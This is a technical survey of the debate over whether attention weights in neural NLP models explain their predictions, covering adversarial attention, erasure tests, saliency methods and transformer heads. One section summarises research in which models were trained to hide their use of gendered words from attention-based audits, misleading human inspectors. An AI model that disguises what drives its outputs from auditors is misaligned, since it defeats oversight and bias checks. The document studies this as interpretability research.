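$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha, \tilde\alpha) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha_t \ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \tilde\alpha_t \ln\frac{\tilde\alpha_t}{m_t}, \qquad m_t = \frac{\alpha_t + \tilde\alpha_t}{2}$$

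Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far two sets of attention weights are from their average. It is 0 if the sets are identical and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2$ or about 0.69, if no word has weight in both. For a text of two words, swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.37.

For a single alternative, the search amounts to this problem:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha, \tilde\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(x, \tilde\alpha),\, \hat{y}(x, \alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

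The prediction could change by at most $\epsilon$ = 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering, where there are many more possible answers. In practice, Jain and Wallace searched for several alternative sets of attention weights at once, favouring sets that differed from one another as well as from the original. They replaced the strict limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding it, so that an optimiser could adjust the weights step by step.

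For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to 0.69. Peaked attention made such weights only slightly harder to find. Every dataset had texts in which one word had a high weight, yet a very different set of weights gave practically the same prediction. In the examples Jain and Wallace printed from eight datasets, the prediction changed by between 0.001 (20 Newsgroups) and 0.006 (AG News, a collection of news articles).

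The clearest exception was the diabetes task. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, the search could not move the attention far without changing the prediction, though it usually could when the model predicted no diabetes. This makes sense if a positive prediction depends on a few words in the summary that indicate diabetes, while a negative one depends on the absence of such words, which no particular word can show.

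Some of the other examples are weaker evidence than they look. The bAbI story reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. A model could get the answer from either occurrence of "garden". In the CNN example, the missing name also appears twice in the article. Alternative weights that move from one occurrence to the other would count as very different, even though both words give the same answer.

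The search also optimises attention weights directly, one text at a time, without regard to how the model computes them. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the model's own attention layer might be unlikely to produce such weights. The search shows only that the rest of the model would give the same prediction if it received them.

### Question answering and other tasks that resisted

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, shuffled attention weights in similar recurrent models and measured how well the models then performed. The last row shows BLEU scores for a translation task, and the other rows show percentages of correct answers.

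| Dataset | Task | Original weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Sentiment | 83.4 | 81.7 |
| IMDB | Sentiment | 90.7 | 85.6 |
| AG News | Topic | 96.4 | 95.5 |
| Yelp | Review rating | 66.7 | 58.9 |
| SNLI | Inference | 75.7 | 34.7 |
| CNN | Question answering | 63.4 | 8.6 |
| Multi30k | Translation | 31.3 | 1.6 |

Shuffling lowers the classifiers' scores by 1 to 8 points but makes the question-answering model almost useless. The 34.7% on SNLI is about what guessing would achieve, since SNLI has three possible labels.

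Vashishth and colleagues attribute the contrast to the number of input texts. With a single text, they argue, attention works as a gate that scales each hidden state up or down, and its weights are not reasons for the prediction. With two texts, the weights depend on both. The comparison with a gate is loose, because under softmax raising one weight lowers the others, while an ordinary gate scales each state independently. It is also unclear why scaling up a word's hidden state could not be part of the reason for a prediction.

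The design of their models offers a simpler explanation. The output layer receives only the weighted sum of hidden states from one text, such as the article. The other text, such as the question, influences the prediction only through the attention weights. Shuffling the weights therefore removes the information about the question that the model needs to answer it.

These results rule out any general claim that attention weights have no effect on predictions, but they don't show that each high weight marks a reason for the answer. Tau is also hard to interpret on CNN, where it is only 0.20 between attention and gradients even though shuffling the weights severely disrupts predictions. The average article has 761 tokens, so most of the pairs that tau counts are irrelevant to the answer.

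When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in a fine-tuned BERT, performance fell substantially even on single-text tasks. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the original dispute mostly concerned encoder models for classification. It tests GPT-2, LLaMA and OPT, redistributing 16–24% of the attention to see whether the models' behaviour changes as predicted.

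### Erasing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) worked independently of Jain and Wallace and applied an easier test. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that the attention layer receives, whatever information those vectors contain, not whether the weights identify the important words.

They trained classifiers on questions from Yahoo Answers, which have 10 topics, and on reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, which have 5 or 10 ratings. Some models had a single attention layer over all the words. Others were hierarchical, with one attention layer over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences. In the hierarchical models, they tested only the layer over sentences.

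Their basic operation sets an attention weight to zero and scales up the others so that they again add up to 1. Without the scaling, the weighted sum would shrink to a size that never occurred in training. If a document's three sentences have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, erasing the first leaves 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two.

Erasing the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random one, and in the exceptions the two weights tended to be nearly equal. So attention carries some information about importance. But the difference in effect was often close to zero, even when the highest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4.

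In the hierarchical models with a recurrent encoder, the predicted class also stayed the same under both erasures for 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset. Serrano and Smith found this surprising, because these models typically attend over ten sentences or fewer. Redundancy in the documents is probably part of the reason. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which could be enough to classify the question.

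To deal with redundancy, they erased weights one after another until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few erasures, because it puts the vectors that matter at the top. Finding the smallest set that flips a decision would require testing every combination, so they compared rankings with each other instead:

- by attention weight, highest first
- by the gradient of the model's confidence in its decision with respect to each attention weight
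- by the product of that gradient and the weight
- at random

Removing attention weights from largest to smallest often flipped a model's decision sooner than removing them in random order, but removing them in order of their gradients flipped it sooner still. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In 10 of the 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals on more than half of all documents.

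Even with the better rankings, a large share of the vectors often had to be erased. This was most striking in the recurrent models that attend over all the words at once, where a text can have hundreds of tokens. An explanation of hundreds of words is not much use to a reader, even if it is accurate.

The comparison between attention and gradients is somewhat uneven, though, because attention weights are never negative and so cannot distinguish a word that supports the decision from one that counts against it. Vashishth and colleagues describe a review that praises a film but regrets that it is not out on video. The highest weights went to "great", "too" and "bad", yet erasing "bad" would only make the model more confident in a positive decision. The gradient order avoids this problem by starting with the vectors whose weights most increase the model's confidence in its decision. Serrano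 and Smith recognise that a looser definition of importance would count influence towards any class.

Their appendix also has a result that favours attention. In 14 of their 24 models, erasing only the vector ranked first by attention flipped more decisions than erasing only the one ranked first by gradient. The gradient ranking's overall lead must therefore come from documents that need several erasures. Attention was still a poor guide to the full set of vectors behind a decision.

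### Why different weights can give the same prediction

If the hidden states are similar, their weighted average is nearly the same whatever the weights are. Mohankumar and colleagues argue that recurrent encoders produce similar hidden states, because each state contains information from the surrounding text as well as from its own word.

In an invented example, a model classifies the review "a dull film" using hidden states with two entries, the first for negative sentiment and the second for positive. The model's score $z$ is 3 times the second entry of the weighted average of these hidden states minus 3 times the first, and the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns it into the probability that the review is positive. The original attention weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, with most of the weight on "dull". The alternative weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, with most of the weight on "a".

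| Encoder | "a" | "dull" | "film" | Probability, original weights | Probability, alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without context | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| Recurrent | (0.78, 0.22) | (0.82, 0.18) | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Without context, the original weights give an average of (0.8, 0.2), a score of −1.8 and a probability of 0.14. The alternative weights give (0.1, 0.9), a score of 2.4 and a probability of 0.92, which reverses the prediction. In the recurrent model, the word "dull" has already affected all three hidden states, so moving attention from "dull" to "a" only changes the average from (0.814, 0.186) to (0.786, 0.214). No set of weights could move this model's prediction below 0.13 or above 0.16, because a weighted average can't be more extreme than the values it combines.

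The heat map for the recurrent model would highlight "dull", and that word is the reason for the negative verdict. But the attention weights have almost no effect on the verdict, because the encoder spread information from "dull" into the representations of other words before the model applied attention.

To measure how alike real hidden states are, Mohankumar and colleagues used a quantity called conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of them all:

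$$\mathrm{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \cos\left(h_t,\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} h_s\right)$$

Conicity is 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction. Across the datasets, the LSTM's hidden states had conicities between 0.43 and 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions. The highest values were for 20 Newsgroups and the tweets.

Real hidden states are thus much less alike than those in the example. A cosine of 0.77 still corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees. Conicity also does not measure which differences the output layer responds to. Two hidden states can point in quite different directions and still contribute the same score, or point in similar directions and contribute different scores. Conicity is therefore a rough indicator, and it does not cleanly separate the tasks where attention matters from those where it doesn't.

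Serrano and Smith got better evidence by changing the encoder. They also trained models whose encoder mixes each word only with its close neighbours, and models with no encoder. Decisions flipped after fewer erasures with the local encoder than with the recurrent one, and after the fewest with no encoder. In the models without an encoder, attention ranked the vectors about as well as gradients did, or better.

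Mohankumar and colleagues kept the LSTM but added its conicity to the training loss, which pushed the hidden states apart. On IMDB, conicity fell from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Shuffling the attention weights now changed the output considerably, and on several datasets decisions flipped after far fewer erasures. The average correlation between attention weights and gradients rose on most datasets, including from 0.72 to 0.96 on 20 Newsgroups, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI.

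The training also changed where the attention went. On Yelp reviews, the ordinary LSTM gave 28.6% of its attention to punctuation marks, which make up 11% of the tokens. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that the hidden state at a full stop may summarize the whole text. In the model with more varied hidden states, punctuation received 3.1% of the attention.

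## The replies, and what counts as an explanation, 2019–2022

Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention weights with gradients and deletions convincing. They objected to their other argument against attention as an explanation, which rests on alternative weights that leave the prediction almost unchanged.

### Two objections to the alternative weights

Training adjusts the attention layer together with the encoder and the output layer, whereas Jain and Wallace set the attention weights directly, separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention was a candidate explanation because the model had learned to attend to those words, and that setting the weights directly removes this connection. They would accept an alternative set of weights as a rival explanation only if a trained model produced it.

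They also hold that attention can offer one explanation among several, and they are not surprised that other attention weights can give the same prediction in a classifier with two classes. The output layer reduces the 179 weighted hidden states of an average film review to a single score. Keeping that score fixed puts one constraint on the weights, and requiring them to add up to 1 puts another, which generally leaves 177 independent directions in which the weights can move.

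The point about detached weights counts against the claim that weights on "was" explain the verdict on a film as well as weights on "waste" do, because no trained model attends that way. It doesn't count against the narrower claim that the output layer did not need the weight on "waste", since changing that weight and watching the prediction is a fair test of this claim, whatever computed the weight originally.

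Whether a second explanation counts against the first depends on what "explanation" means, as Wiegreffe and Pinter admit. If an explanation only has to be a plausible story about the decision, a second story does not refute the first, and the right test is to ask people. If it has to identify the inputs that led the model to its prediction, they agree that finding very different attention weights for the same prediction would count against attention as an explanation. They therefore kept Jain and Wallace's question and designed four tests of their own.

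### Uniform weights and new random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test was whether the models needed attention at all. They retrained the models on six of Jain and Wallace's two-class datasets, with the same fixed weight on every word. The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of positive cases it finds).

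| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

(The anemia task, like the diabetes one, uses hospital discharge summaries. The model has to tell chronic from acute anemia.)

Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it," and they dropped the two news datasets from their other tests. They kept SST as a borderline case. One of the dropped datasets was 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace had found some of their lowest correlations.

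However, testing a model that never learned attention shows little about how much another model relies on the attention it learned. When Vashishth and colleagues trained a model with uniform weights on IMDB, accuracy fell by 0.8 points, but when they imposed uniform weights on a model that had learned its own, it fell by 6.3. So a trained model can depend on its attention weights even on a dataset where a model trained without them does almost as well. On AG News the two drops were 0.1 and 0.7 points, so leaving out that dataset seems fair.

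Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had no baseline for how much attention weights normally vary. To establish one, they trained eight models on each dataset, changing only the random seed, which sets the parameters' starting values. The weights hardly changed between seeds on SST but varied widely on the diabetes summaries without a diagnosis. This makes Jain and Wallace's very different weights for those summaries less impressive, since ordinary retraining also changes the weights a lot.

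This does not clearly help the case for attention as an explanation. If a new seed changes which words a heat map highlights while the model performs about as well, a doctor should not take the highlighted words as facts about the patient's record, though they may still accurately describe the particular model that produced them.

### A model trained to attend elsewhere

Wiegreffe and Pinter then tried to meet their own standard for a rival, and trained a complete second model to give the same predictions with different attention. For each text $i$, the loss is

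$$\mathcal{L}^{(i)} = \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}_a^{(i)}, \hat{y}_b^{(i)}\big) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\alpha_a^{(i)} \,\|\, \alpha_b^{(i)}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b) = \sum_t \alpha_{a,t} \ln \frac{\alpha_{a,t}}{\alpha_{b,t}}$$

Here $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original model. The first term penalises the adversary for predictions that differ from the original's. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets of attention weights match and grows as the adversary puts weight on words to which the original gives almost none. A larger $\lambda$ makes the attention weights differ more but the predictions match less closely. Since the adversary uses one set of parameters for all texts, its attention weights cannot be optimised separately for each text, as they were in Jain and Wallace's search.

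The table gives F1 for the original models and for two adversaries per dataset. The moderate adversary has the highest F1 among those with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence above 0.4. The extreme adversary is the first to exceed 0.6 as $\lambda$ rises. The maximum possible divergence is about 0.69.

| Dataset | Original F1 | Moderate adversary: F1 (divergence) | Extreme adversary: F1 (divergence) |
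|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 (0.41) | 0.690 (0.65) |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 (0.48) | 0.895 (0.67) |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 (0.41) | 0.905 (0.62) |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 (0.51) | 0.815 (0.62) |

So on IMDB and SST, a properly trained model can attend to very different words and still classify about as well. This is most of what Jain and Wallace had claimed, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that it should caution anyone who looks to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation". On the diabetes task, the extreme adversary loses 8.5 points. This fits Jain and Wallace's own finding that it was hard to find alternative attention weights that preserved positive diabetes predictions.

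Searching for alternative attention weights separately for each text still overstated how freely attention can move. For the same change in predictions, the search found weights that diverged much further from the original ones than those of any trained adversary. In a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the search moved all of the weight onto one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary kept a weight above 0.1 on several words.

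Wiegreffe and Pinter's appendix includes a control run with $\lambda$ set to 0, which trains the second model only to match the original's predictions, not to attend differently. Its attention weights also came out close to the original's, with average divergences between 0.04 and 0.10. Very different weights are possible on these datasets, but training did not produce them unless the objective rewarded the difference.

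### Attention as a guide for a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter reasoned that if the adversary's weights explain predictions as well as the original weights do, they should be as useful for picking out the words that matter. They built a model that processes each word separately and combines the results using weights fixed in advance for each text. They compared uniform weights, weights that this simple model learned, weights from the original LSTM, and weights from an adversary with $\lambda$ = 0.001.

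| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself on all four datasets, though only slightly on SST. Because the simple model has no access to context, the words with high weights must themselves carry information about the answer. This is some evidence against Jain and Wallace's suspicion that a weight on a hidden state reveals little about the word at that position.

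The simple model did badly on SST and IMDB when given the adversary's weights, even though the adversarial LSTMs that produced them had themselves scored 0.815 and 0.905. On SST, the simple model scored lower than the roughly 0.67 it would have got by labelling every sentence positive. The diabetes result is less clear, because the adversarial LSTM's own score had already fallen to 0.690.

Anemia is the exception, since the adversary's weights guided the simple model as well as the original ones did. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that positive cases dominate this dataset and tend to contain a few telling words, which an adversary can hardly avoid. The adversary's weights also stayed closer to the originals here, but the divergence was still large, at 0.58 against more than 0.61 elsewhere. On this dataset, two quite different sets of weights seem to pick out useful words.

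The test measures whether the weights are useful, and useful weights need not be faithful. "Waste" may be excellent evidence that a review is negative, and a second model may perform better when the weights emphasize that word, even if the first model's prediction did not depend on it.

### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, addressed a more practical worry. If an auditor checks a model for gender bias by looking at its attention weights, the developer might be able to make those weights look innocent.

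Pruthi et al. (2020) chose tasks in which predictions depend heavily on certain words, such as gendered pronouns, and added a penalty to the loss for putting attention on those words. The trained models gave the words very little attention but still used them, and lost little accuracy. This worked for several kinds of model, including BERT, and people who looked at the resulting attention maps wrongly thought the models were unbiased.

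This result supports Jain and Wallace's position. The complaint about detached weights does not apply, because the model itself computes the deceptive weights. The result also involves a set of words that the model is known to rely on, which both 2019 papers lacked. When the weights on those words are near zero, the attention map misrepresents their importance to the prediction.

The experiments don't show that ordinary training hides a model's use of a word, and the control run with $\lambda$ = 0 suggests that attention weights don't drift far unless training pushes them to. A developer inspecting her own model therefore has less reason to distrust the weights than an auditor who receives a model from someone else. For the auditor, an attention map that gives a word little weight is no evidence that the model ignores it.

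### What a second set of weights can prove

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side takes for granted about reasoning in a model. Jacovi and Goldberg looked for the assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness and found three, none of which they necessarily endorse:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
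- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of each other.

They place Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary under the assumption about two models, and Jain and Wallace's alternative weights under the assumption about similar inputs. Serrano and Smith's erasures rely on the assumption that contributions are independent.

The assumption about two models is false if taken literally. Two programs can sort the same list correctly by different methods, and a faithful description of one would be wrong for the other. So if Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary uses different words to make its predictions, both attention maps could be faithful to their own models. The adversary would then show that predictions don't determine attention weights, but not that the weights misdescribe the model that computed them.

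Jain and Wallace's experiment does not have this gap, since it changes only the model's attention weights. Its weakness, which Wiegreffe and Pinter identified, is that the model would never have produced the alternative weights. Neither experiment settles the question, and it is hard to see how a better search for alternative weights could.

A more radical position is that no such experiment could be relevant. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the dispute, reports an argument by Grimsley and colleagues that attention weights cannot causally explain a model's behaviour, because nobody can isolate the attention layer's link to the output from the rest of the model. The argument goes too far, because an experimenter can overwrite the weights while leaving every earlier activation unchanged, and the resulting changes in later parts of the model are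 the effect she wants to measure. However, she cannot assume that the model works normally in the altered state.

### Faithful on which task?

Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and the degree can differ between models, tasks and groups of inputs. A method might, for example, be unfaithful for question answering but faithful for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. For attention, the evidence across tasks suggests roughly the opposite.

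Vashishth and colleagues' uniform weights show this more clearly than their shuffling does, because a model trained with uniform weights from the start has the chance to learn another way to solve the task. On film reviews it does so and loses less than a point. On SNLI it loses 41.8 points, which leaves it at chance level, and on the CNN questions it drops from 63.4% to 32.6%. Translation on Multi30k falls from 31.3 BLEU to 20.9.

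Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only two-class classification and left question answering and translation for later work. Both sides of the original exchange therefore drew most of their firm conclusions from tasks where attention contributes least. As with the shuffling results, though, a model can depend on its attention layer without every high weight being a reason for its answer.

Vashishth and colleagues also took 200 examples and asked people whether the three words with the highest attention weights were relevant to the prediction. Bibal and colleagues report that the raters agreed very closely, which suggests that people can judge the relevance of such words reliably. In Jacovi and Goldberg's view, this test measures plausibility and cannot count as evidence of faithfulness.

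They illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model had used.

### Saliency methods as the alternative

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought the debate had skipped the more basic question of why researchers should use attention to explain predictions at all. The goal in most of the papers was to tell a developer which input words mattered most for a prediction, and researchers already had input saliency methods designed for that purpose.

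The plain gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a word, which differs from how much the word contributed. If a model's score is $3a + b$ and the input is $a = 0$, $b = 2$, the score is more sensitive to $a$, but all of it comes from $b$. Multiplying the gradient by the input corrects this. For the model's output $f_c$ for class $c$ and the vector $x_i$ of word $i$, the saliency is

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x_{1:n}) \cdot x_i$$

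This still fails when the model is so confident that its output barely responds to any small change, as with the film review that got a probability of 0.01. Integrated gradients, a further method, deals with this by starting from a blank input $b$, moving to the real one in $m$ steps, and averaging the gradients along the way:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f_c\!\left(b_{1:n} + \frac{k}{m}\,(x_{1:n} - b_{1:n})\right) \cdot (x_i - b_i)$$

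Leave-one-out deletion and the relevance method that Voita and colleagues used on translation heads are saliency methods too.

Bastings and Filippova's main argument is that saliency methods typically follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes one point in the middle, where the vectors may already mix several words. They add that researchers often judge attention by comparing it with gradients, and could simply use the gradients instead. Attention is not much more convenient, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. They also cite work on translation, where attention matters a great deal, in which saliency methods matched source words to their translations better than attention did.

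They conclude that no argument for attention is possible for this goal and this user, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They acknowledge that some saliency methods have produced unreliable results. They also acknowledge that blanking out a word gives the model an input unlike anything in its training, which may by itself change the output.

According to Bibal and colleagues, Neely and colleagues compared attention with several established methods, including integrated gradients. The methods agreed only slightly with one another, and Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement should not be used to test an explanation. The preference for saliency methods therefore rests more on what they take into account than on any proof that their answers are right.

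The same result weakens the part of Jain and Wallace's case that Wiegreffe and Pinter had conceded. A low correlation between attention and gradients counts less against attention if respected measures also disagree with each other. Some of the problem remains, because in Jain and Wallace's experiments gradients and deletions agreed better with each other than with attention.

Bastings and Filippova consider it worthwhile to study what attention heads do in a transformer, and they cite the work of Voita and colleagues and Michel and colleagues as examples. Bibal and colleagues make a related distinction between local explanations, which account for one decision, and global ones, which describe the model in general. Nearly all of the dispute was about local explanations, whereas Clark and colleagues' account of a direct-object head is a global one.

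The survey goes further and says that heads with grammatical patterns make attention a global explanation for grammatical tasks. But finding a pattern in a head doesn't show that the model uses it. Kovaleva and colleagues' models could do without either of their two frame heads, at least when only one was removed at a time.

By 2022 there were enough papers on the question for a survey, but they had little common ground. Bibal and colleagues complain in their survey that researchers from different areas often did not cite each other, and that many tested one or two tasks of their own choosing, with different encoders. They consider it an open question how to measure faithfulness, since the gradient-based methods usually used as the reference can be misleading. One remedy they favour is training attention to match the words that people highlight. This often improves a model's accuracy, but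 it makes the weights more plausible by design, and researchers would still have to check that the model uses them.

### Transformers with fixed attention patterns

Most of this evidence concerns a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network. An attention map can explain a particular text only because it changes with the text, so one way to see whether the evidence matters for transformers is to hold their attention weights fixed across texts.

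Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, did this to BERT and to its relatives RoBERTa and DeBERTa, in two sizes each. For every head $h$, they averaged the attention patterns $A_i^h$ over a collection $D$ of texts and used the result on every input:

$$C^h = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} A_i^h$$

The head still moves information that depends on the text between positions, but in fixed proportions. Hassid and colleagues then froze each model and trained a small classifier on its vectors for six tasks. The table shows the results for the smaller RoBERTa, both with these fixed proportions and with the heads' output removed. CoLA scores are correlations with the right answers, where guessing gives 0, and the other scores are accuracy or F1.

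| Task | Original patterns | Average patterns | Heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Across all models and tasks, holding every attention pattern fixed lowered the score by 8% on average, and in nearly all cases half of the heads could have fixed patterns with no major loss. Hassid and colleagues report a largest drop of 20%, but the CoLA row shows a drop of about a third.

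About 90% of the average patterns had a diagonal, with each token attending mostly to itself or its neighbours, and about 40% put most of their weight on the start and separator tokens. Clark and colleagues and Kovaleva and colleagues had found the same patterns by inspection. Most of what a heat map of such a head shows for a particular sentence would appear for any sentence, even though it looks like a finding about that one.

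Hassid and colleagues suggest that explanations taken from attention patterns may not be crucial to the models' success. The table supports a narrower claim, that the weights matter a great deal for finding names but their variation from text to text matters little. Removing the heads lowers the score on this task from 0.92 to 0.57, while keeping their patterns the same for every text lowers it only to 0.89. Such weights can be essential to a prediction without explaining why one text got a different prediction from another.

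The experiment probably also understates the role of varying attention. The new classifier draws on the vectors from every layer and trains on the altered model, so it can make up for some of the damage. The models that originally performed best lost the most when their attention patterns were held fixed, which suggests that part of their advantage came from attending differently to different texts.

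In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to models that predict the next token, aiming to reduce the computation needed for training. Halfway through training, they gave fixed patterns to the quarter of heads whose attention varied least between texts. They used perplexity to measure how much this worsened the model's predictions. A perplexity of 24 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely tokens.

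In a model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads, fixing the attention patterns of the 36 heads that varied least raised perplexity by 0.77%, from 23.86 to 24.05. In a model with a billion parameters, fixing a quarter of the heads raised it by 0.51%. Fixing half of the heads raised perplexity by 2.5% in the smaller model and 2.0% in the larger one. Choosing the quarter at random nearly doubled the increase in the smaller model. With the same amount of training, the smaller model also did better with the patterns fixed than with those heads removed.

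The timing of the replacement matters more for the question of explanation. Fixing a quarter of the heads between 25% and 60% of the way through training lowered performance by around 0.7%, since the other heads had time to adapt. Fixing them after training lowered it by 8.2%. Pruning had shown a similar contrast between models that could be retrained and models that could not. The result after training is the relevant one for explaining a finished model's output, and it shows that the model relied on variation in even the steadiest quarter of its heads.

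Li and colleagues fixed a tenth of the heads in Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, without retraining it. Its accuracy on five tasks fell by only 0.37 points on average.

The objection to attention maps therefore also applies to transformers, but in a changed form. In a sizeable minority of heads, the attention pattern mostly reflects position, so a reader can learn almost nothing from it about the particular text. Other heads respond to the text, and models rely on them, but neither study tested whether the weights of those heads correctly identify the reasons for a prediction.

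### How later papers describe the outcome

Later writers disagree about which side won the dispute. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, describe a field that had turned against attention weights as explanations, and they try to refute that view. They start from a proof that part of an attention pattern can have no effect on a head's output. They argue that after they remove that part, what remains determines the prediction and can still serve as a set of attention weights.

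However, Naim and Asher's proof that the remaining weights are never negative is mistaken. For three tokens whose transformed vectors are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2, with attention weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their method gives new weights of about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. The output is the same, but −0.15 cannot be a share of the head's attention.

Kadem and Zheng take a middle position in their 2026 review. They argue that attention gives a "partial but valuable explanatory signal" if researchers test it by intervention, and that heat maps are good for suggesting hypotheses. The review summarizes current practice sensibly, but its history of the field is doubtful. It credits Wiegreffe and Pinter with arguing that causal intervention is necessary, but they mainly objected to an intervention that changed only the attention weights. It also credits Jacovi and Goldberg with two measures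 of faithfulness based on removing parts of the input, but Jacovi and Goldberg had attributed those measures to others.

Support for intervention comes mostly from experiments that removed heads. Those experiments tested whether a model needs a head, not whether the head's weights explain a prediction.

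## Adding the value vectors to the weights, 2020–2023

Researchers first labeled heads using attention weights alone, but a transformer head multiplies each weight by a transformed vector before adding the result to the residual stream. From 2020, several groups built measures that include these vectors. The measures explained some odd findings about BERT, such as its heavy attention to a token with no meaning.

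### Norm-weighted attention

A head's output at position $i$ is the sum of the terms $\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed to measure each token's contribution by the length, or norm, of its term:

$$\|\alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j)\| = \alpha_{i,j}\, \|f(x_j)\|$$

The two sides are equal because attention weights are never negative. In this invented example, the measure reverses the order of three tokens:

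| Token | Attention weight | Length of $f(x)$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Third | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.30 |

A heat map of the weights would highlight the first token, which adds the least to the output.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much the lengths vary in practice by running BERT on the 992 Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. The standard deviation of the lengths within a head was 22% of their mean, averaged over all heads. In head 2-4, where the lengths varied most, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

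So the example is more extreme than most cases in BERT. If one ordinary word has a weight of 0.8 and another has 0.1, the lengths of their vectors should rarely reverse their ranking. Length matters more when the weights are close, or when a token's vector is much shorter than usual.

### The separator token again

The separator is such a token. Kobayashi and colleagues calculated the Spearman rank correlation between attention weights and the lengths of the transformed vectors. This measure compares the order of two sets of values and runs from −1 to 1.

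| Attended token | Correlation between weight and length |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Start token | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

Within one head and one text, the separator's transformed vector is the same no matter which position attends to it. The correlation of −0.69 must therefore come mainly from differences between heads. Heads that put a lot of weight on the separator tend to have a short vector for it.

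This supports the no-operation hypothesis and supplies the mechanism that Clark and colleagues' gradient test could not. With norm-weighted attention, the large peaks at the separator, the start token and punctuation mostly vanish. These tokens' contributions are small but not zero, and vector lengths alone can't rule out that later layers respond to them.

For ordinary words, the correlation between attention weight and vector length is −0.06, so high weights do not systematically go with short vectors. This gives some support to grammatical labels such as "direct-object head", which depend on which ordinary word gets the most weight.

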